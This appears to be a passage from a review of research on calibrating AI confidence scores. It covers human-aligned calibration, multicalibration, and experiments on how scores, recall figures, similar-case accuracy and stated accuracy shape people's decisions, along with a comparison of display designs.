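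Untrained models often failed this test. Some questions needed three linked facts, each in its own paragraph. When a model had the first two paragraphs but not the third, its confidence was 0.71, yet it answered correctly only 6% of the time. Unlike the students in the coin experiment, who gave the amount of evidence too little weight, this model gave it too much. Its confidence rose with each relevant paragraph, even though it needed all three to work out the answer.

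After the model was trained on many combinations of evidence, its confidence when given the first two paragraphs fell to 0.16. For Kimi K2.6, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.32–0.43 to 0.47–0.63 across the three sets of questions. In one case about a newborn with a bowel disorder, training lowered a model's confidence based on the patient's history alone from 96% to 50%, but the model was still overconfident, since its success rate was 20%.

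Giving a model more past cases can also make its probabilities less accurate. In one simulation by Dai and colleagues, models estimated the chance that a journal or conference would accept a paper. GPT-5.6 Luna's average error, measured against the true probabilities, rose from 0.199 with no past decisions to 0.411 with 50. But the same 50 decisions reduced the error of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203. Past cases improved both models' estimates when the task was to predict whether companies would default on their debts.

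A designer who displays a score beside retrieved documents should test it with different sets of documents. If removing the only passage that supports an answer makes the model wrong much more often but hardly changes its score, users who rely on the score will get no warning that the passage is missing.

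## Displays tested for better use of scores and evidence

Even a well-calibrated score can lead to bad decisions. Users may misread it, as the hospital staff did when they mistook the peaks of a shaded band for the most uncertain days. Users may also see a score of 95% and not open the source, even when a mistake would be serious enough that a 5% risk justifies checking.

People may also combine the score badly with what they already know. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and a program's calibrated score is also 80%. If both estimates come from the same scan, the probability is still about 80%. If they come from independent evidence, and the disease was as likely as not beforehand, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to give 16 to 1, or about 94%. The doctor can't tell from the score which calculation applies.

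### Matching scores to the user's own confidence

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that a useful score must fit the user's own confidence as well as the outcomes. They assume that a sensible user is consistent, so a doctor who would treat a patient given some score and some level of her own confidence would also treat a patient for whom both were higher. They prove that, with some perfectly calibrated scores, no consistent user can make the best decisions.

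In an invented example, a doctor first judges whether each of 400 patients is likely to be ill, then sees a program's score.

| Program's score | Doctor thinks illness unlikely | Doctor thinks illness likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 100 are ill | no patients |
| 55% | 65 of 100 are ill | 45 of 100 are ill |
| 90% | no patients | 90 of 100 are ill |

The scores are calibrated, since 110 of the 200 patients at 55% are ill. The doctor's judgment is also informative. Overall, 135 of the 200 patients she thinks are ill really are, compared with 75 of the other 200. But at a score of 55%, she would do best to treat the patients she thinks are healthy and send home the ones she thinks are ill, which no sensible doctor would do. If she treats everyone with that score, she makes the right decision for 110 patients instead of the 120 she could get right.

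To rule out such cases, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez require that the true probability never falls when the user's confidence and the score both rise or stay the same. Let *h* be the user's confidence that an event will happen, before seeing the score, and *s* the AI's score for the same event. Then

if *h* ≤ *h*′ and *s* ≤ *s*′, then P(event | *h*, *s*) ≤ P(event | *h*′, *s*′)

They call this property alignment. The example violates it by 20 percentage points, because at a score of 55% the probability of illness falls from 65% to 45% as the doctor's confidence rises. With perfect alignment, a consistent user can make the best decisions that the two sources of confidence allow.

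One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. This is multicalibration, with levels of confidence as the groups. For patients with the middle score in the example, the program would then show 65% if the doctor thinks they are healthy and 45% otherwise, and she could simply follow it. But the program would have to ask for her judgment first, and its designer would need records of many earlier judgments and their outcomes.

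Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in other researchers' data on 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. The participants identified art periods, sarcasm, cities and high earners with help from an AI. People with the AI's help outperformed the AI alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. In the art task, the AI's help raised people's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82, but the AI alone reached 0.87. With only four tasks, this pattern could easily have arisen by chance, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution because they could not vary alignment within a task.

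### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. For each probability the AI gave, one pile was redder than that probability implied and another was blacker by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated.

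The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure and too many when it was blacker. So at any given AI figure, red tended to be more likely when people were less confident of red, as with the doctor's patients. The largest violation of alignment was 20 points in this group, 6 points in a group that saw unbiased samples, and 10 points in a group whose samples were biased the other way.

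People whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. Better calibration can't explain this, because the least aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error.

However, the groups had also seen different cards. In the least aligned group, the misleading samples pulled people's guesses towards the AI's figure, so people disagreed with the AI less often and it had fewer chances to correct a mistake. A fourth group tests the effect of changing the score more cleanly. It saw equally misleading samples, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures for each level of confidence, using data from other participants. This reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12, but people made the best final guess only about 2 points more often.

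Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer adjustments or more data. But they knew the exact contents of every pile, an advantage most designers lack. A hospital would know only whether each patient turned out to be ill, so it would need many more cases to make the same adjustment.

### Adding information in steps

A designer can leave the score unchanged and add information that helps people interpret it. *Why not both?* (2025) tested this with 112 participants (120 according to its abstract), who judged whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. They answered alone, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The model was right 75% of the time, about as often as the participants.

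The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw only the prediction, and the second also saw the model's probability. The third saw both, plus the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model correctly identifies. The fourth saw all of this and charts of how much each feature, such as age or education, influenced the prediction.

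Final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the one that saw only predictions. The paper concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy. But people who saw only predictions started with lower accuracy and improved on their first answers by more, on average, than any other group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding a probability made the advice more useful.

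People gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident. They learned how the model worked from the added charts. In a final test, 64% of the group with charts could name the feature that mattered most for a particular person, compared with none in the other groups. They were also better at predicting the model's answers, but no better at spotting its errors. When both they and the model were confident, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the model's advice.

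Showing people the model's recall changed their behaviour in a way that may have been a mistake. Among people who were unsure when the model was confident, those who saw recall switched to a prediction of low income in 89% of trials, compared with 60% for those who saw only the probability. For predictions of high income, the rates were 41% with recall and 57% without. The paper presents this as a benefit because the model's recall was 91% for low earners and much lower for high earners.

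But recall does not measure how often a prediction is right. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are high earners, and a model correctly identifies 100 of them and wrongly labels 20 low earners as high. Its recall for high earners is only 50%, but 83% of its high-income predictions (100 of 120) are right. Anyone who distrusts those predictions because recall is low has confused the two percentages. Kliegr and colleagues list this error, called confusion of the inverse, among their twenty biases. A designer can avoid it by showing how often each kind of prediction is right.

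### The AI's record on similar cases

A display can also show how often the AI was right on similar cases. Wang et al. (2026) favour this approach in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, an article for doctors. They cite a study of 272 people in which showing the AI's record on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have already described the original experiment. After ten practice questions, participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and learned the right answer each time. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. The experiment involved no doctors or patients.

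To find similar cases, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict the AI's mistakes. Each final branch held a group of similar people, and the display gave the percentage of that group for whom the AI had been right, such as 82.5%.

The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that four had a misleadingly high confidence score and similar-case figure, and four had low ones. The table's first column of results comes from the paper. The other columns show approximate rates for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regressions.

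| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed errors with high figures | Followed errors with low figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 94% | 50% |
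| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 48% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. Similar-case results were not clearly better than stating the overall accuracy, because the difference between them was 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. An ordinary confidence score did at least as well as the similar-case figure.

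The original data do not support the claim, in the article for doctors, that similar-case results are especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". People who saw those results followed the AI's overconfident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction, and slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, though the latter difference was not reliable.

Both displays made people more likely to reject the AI's errors when its confidence score was low and more likely to accept them when the score was high, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Most of the gain in accuracy came from people following correct advice more often. The result could be quite different for an AI whose errors mostly have low scores, or mostly high ones.

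The similar-case display also left out the number of similar people. A user would see the same 82.5% whether it came from 40 people or 4,000, so this experiment doesn't test whether people neglect the number of cases.

### Similarity ratings and stated accuracy

Face-matching programs check whether two photographs show the same person, usually by calculating how different the faces are and comparing the result with a threshold. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a program that gives a distance from 0 to 1 and reports a mismatch above 0.40. A pair at 0.39 and a pair at 0.41 therefore get opposite results, although both are near the threshold.

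Showing a similarity rating might alert users to borderline cases. Kokje and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this idea. Carragher and Hancock showed ratings alongside the program's verdict, and Mueller and colleagues showed ratings instead of the verdict. Neither study found that ratings improved performance, though Mueller and colleagues found that verdicts alone made people's responses more biased. Ratings may not have helped because a similarity rating is not a confidence score. To see how sure the program is, a user has to know the threshold and work out how far the rating is from it.

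Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of stating an overall accuracy. Ninety-four people judged 192 pairs of faces, some without an AI and the rest with verdicts that they believed came from three different programs. One program was supposedly 95% accurate, another 70% accurate, and the third of unknown accuracy. In fact, all the verdicts came from the same program, which was right about 93% of the time.

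Overall performance did not differ reliably between people told the program was 70% accurate, those told it was 95% accurate, and those given no accuracy figure. Compared with "95%", the label "70%" reduced the odds of a correct answer by 17% when the program was right and raised them by about 44% when it was wrong. The program was rarely wrong, so the greater caution brought no overall benefit. People did about as well with no stated accuracy as with "95%".

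### Proposals for making the number of cases matter

None of these displays showed people how much data a prediction was based on. Kliegr and colleagues suggest several ways to do this for machine-learned rules, but say their suggestions have limited support from applied research and need testing.

The main proposal is to use counts, so that software would describe a rule as right for "80 out of 100" films and give its support as an absolute number instead of a share of the table. The proposal draws on research in which people made fewer errors with frequencies than with percentages, but that research dealt mostly with combining probabilities, not with judging the size of a sample. The students in the coin experiment already had counts and still gave too little weight to the number of spins. Simplifying a count, for example to "8 out of 10", also hides the sample size.

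In the film-rule experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, counts shown beside the percentages had no detectable influence. But no group saw the percentages alone, so the counts may have weakened the percentages' effect.

Another proposal is to use a rule's support to calculate an interval around its confidence. Without doing any arithmetic, users would see a much wider range beside the film rule with 11 films than beside the one with 125. In the closest test with AI outputs, the hospital staff often misread the shaded band. That band showed uncertainty over a series of days, so a single interval printed beside a rule may be easier to understand.

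Kliegr and colleagues also recommend explaining why larger samples are more reliable. When users set the minimum support for a search, the software could tell them how precise the resulting confidence figures will be. They cite an experiment in which auditors who were given a formula for sample size chose larger samples than auditors who relied on intuition. This suggests that an aid can change how much evidence professionals ask for, although the auditors were planning a sample rather than judging an existing one.

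Finally, software could remove rules that have very high confidence but little support, or that fail a test of statistical significance, so that users can't overrate them. But some rare patterns are real, and an analyst looking for a rare disease or an unusual fraud might lose the most valuable rules.

### Comparing the options

Any display that makes people more cautious will also make them reject some right answers. For yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *x* the increase in the share of its wrong answers that people reject, and *y* the increase in the share of its right answers that they reject. Then

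change in people's accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *x* − *a* × *y*

If the AI is right 80% of the time, *x* has to be more than four times *y* for people's accuracy to improve, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times. A cautious display can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

| Display | What it is meant to correct | Evidence | Cost when the AI is right |
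|---|---|---|---|
| Count beside the percentage | Neglect of the number of cases | No detectable influence in the film-rule experiment, which had low power | Users may mark down a score that already allows for a small sample |
| Interval | The same neglect, without requiring users to do the arithmetic | Hospital staff often misread a shaded band | Users who go by the lower end may reject good outputs |
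| Verbal label | Difficulty with numbers | Labels and hedges affect acceptance, but can be as miscalibrated as numbers | People often reject right advice with a low label |
| Evidence before the score | Accepting an output without forming a judgment | Indirect, mostly from research on the order of information | Extra time, and a wrong first answer that may be hard to give up |
| No score | Too much influence from the number | People with only a prediction did slightly worse than those with a score in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues | People follow right advice somewhat less often |

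A count is most useful beside a raw percentage. If the designer has already corrected the score for a small sample, the display should indicate this, or users may discount it again.

Words may be easier to read than numbers, but they are less precise, and people can mistake weak support expressed in words for evidence against a claim. Kliegr and colleagues describe research on forensic evidence in which people who received weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty. In a comparison of numbers, words, tables and visual scales, people were least prone to this error with numbers. A label such as "slightly more likely than not" might likewise make people doubt an answer it was meant to support.

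Showing the evidence first gives users a chance to form a judgment before the AI influences them. Asking them to disregard the AI may not work. In a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, correct AI verdicts improved people's accuracy even when they were told to ignore the verdicts. Users can also be influenced too much by the evidence they read first. In a study of health searches cited by Kliegr and colleagues, rearranging the documents removed this effect, but asking people to label each document as for or against the claim did not.

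In the experiments with logic puzzles, city photographs and medical students, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the results can't show whether this order helps. Asking for the user's judgment first is still practical, because the program needs it to align its scores. The main drawback of reading a source is that it takes longer than reading a score or a generated explanation.

Leaving out the score removes a possible source of false confidence, but users will still guess how sure the AI is from its wording and reputation. They also lose a useful warning when the AI is unsure. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people followed about 63% of the AI's low-confidence errors when they saw only the prediction, and about 50% when they also saw the score. Designers have a better reason to leave the score out if they have not been able to calibrate it for the task, since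 exaggerated scores led people in the city-photograph experiment to accept more wrong advice.
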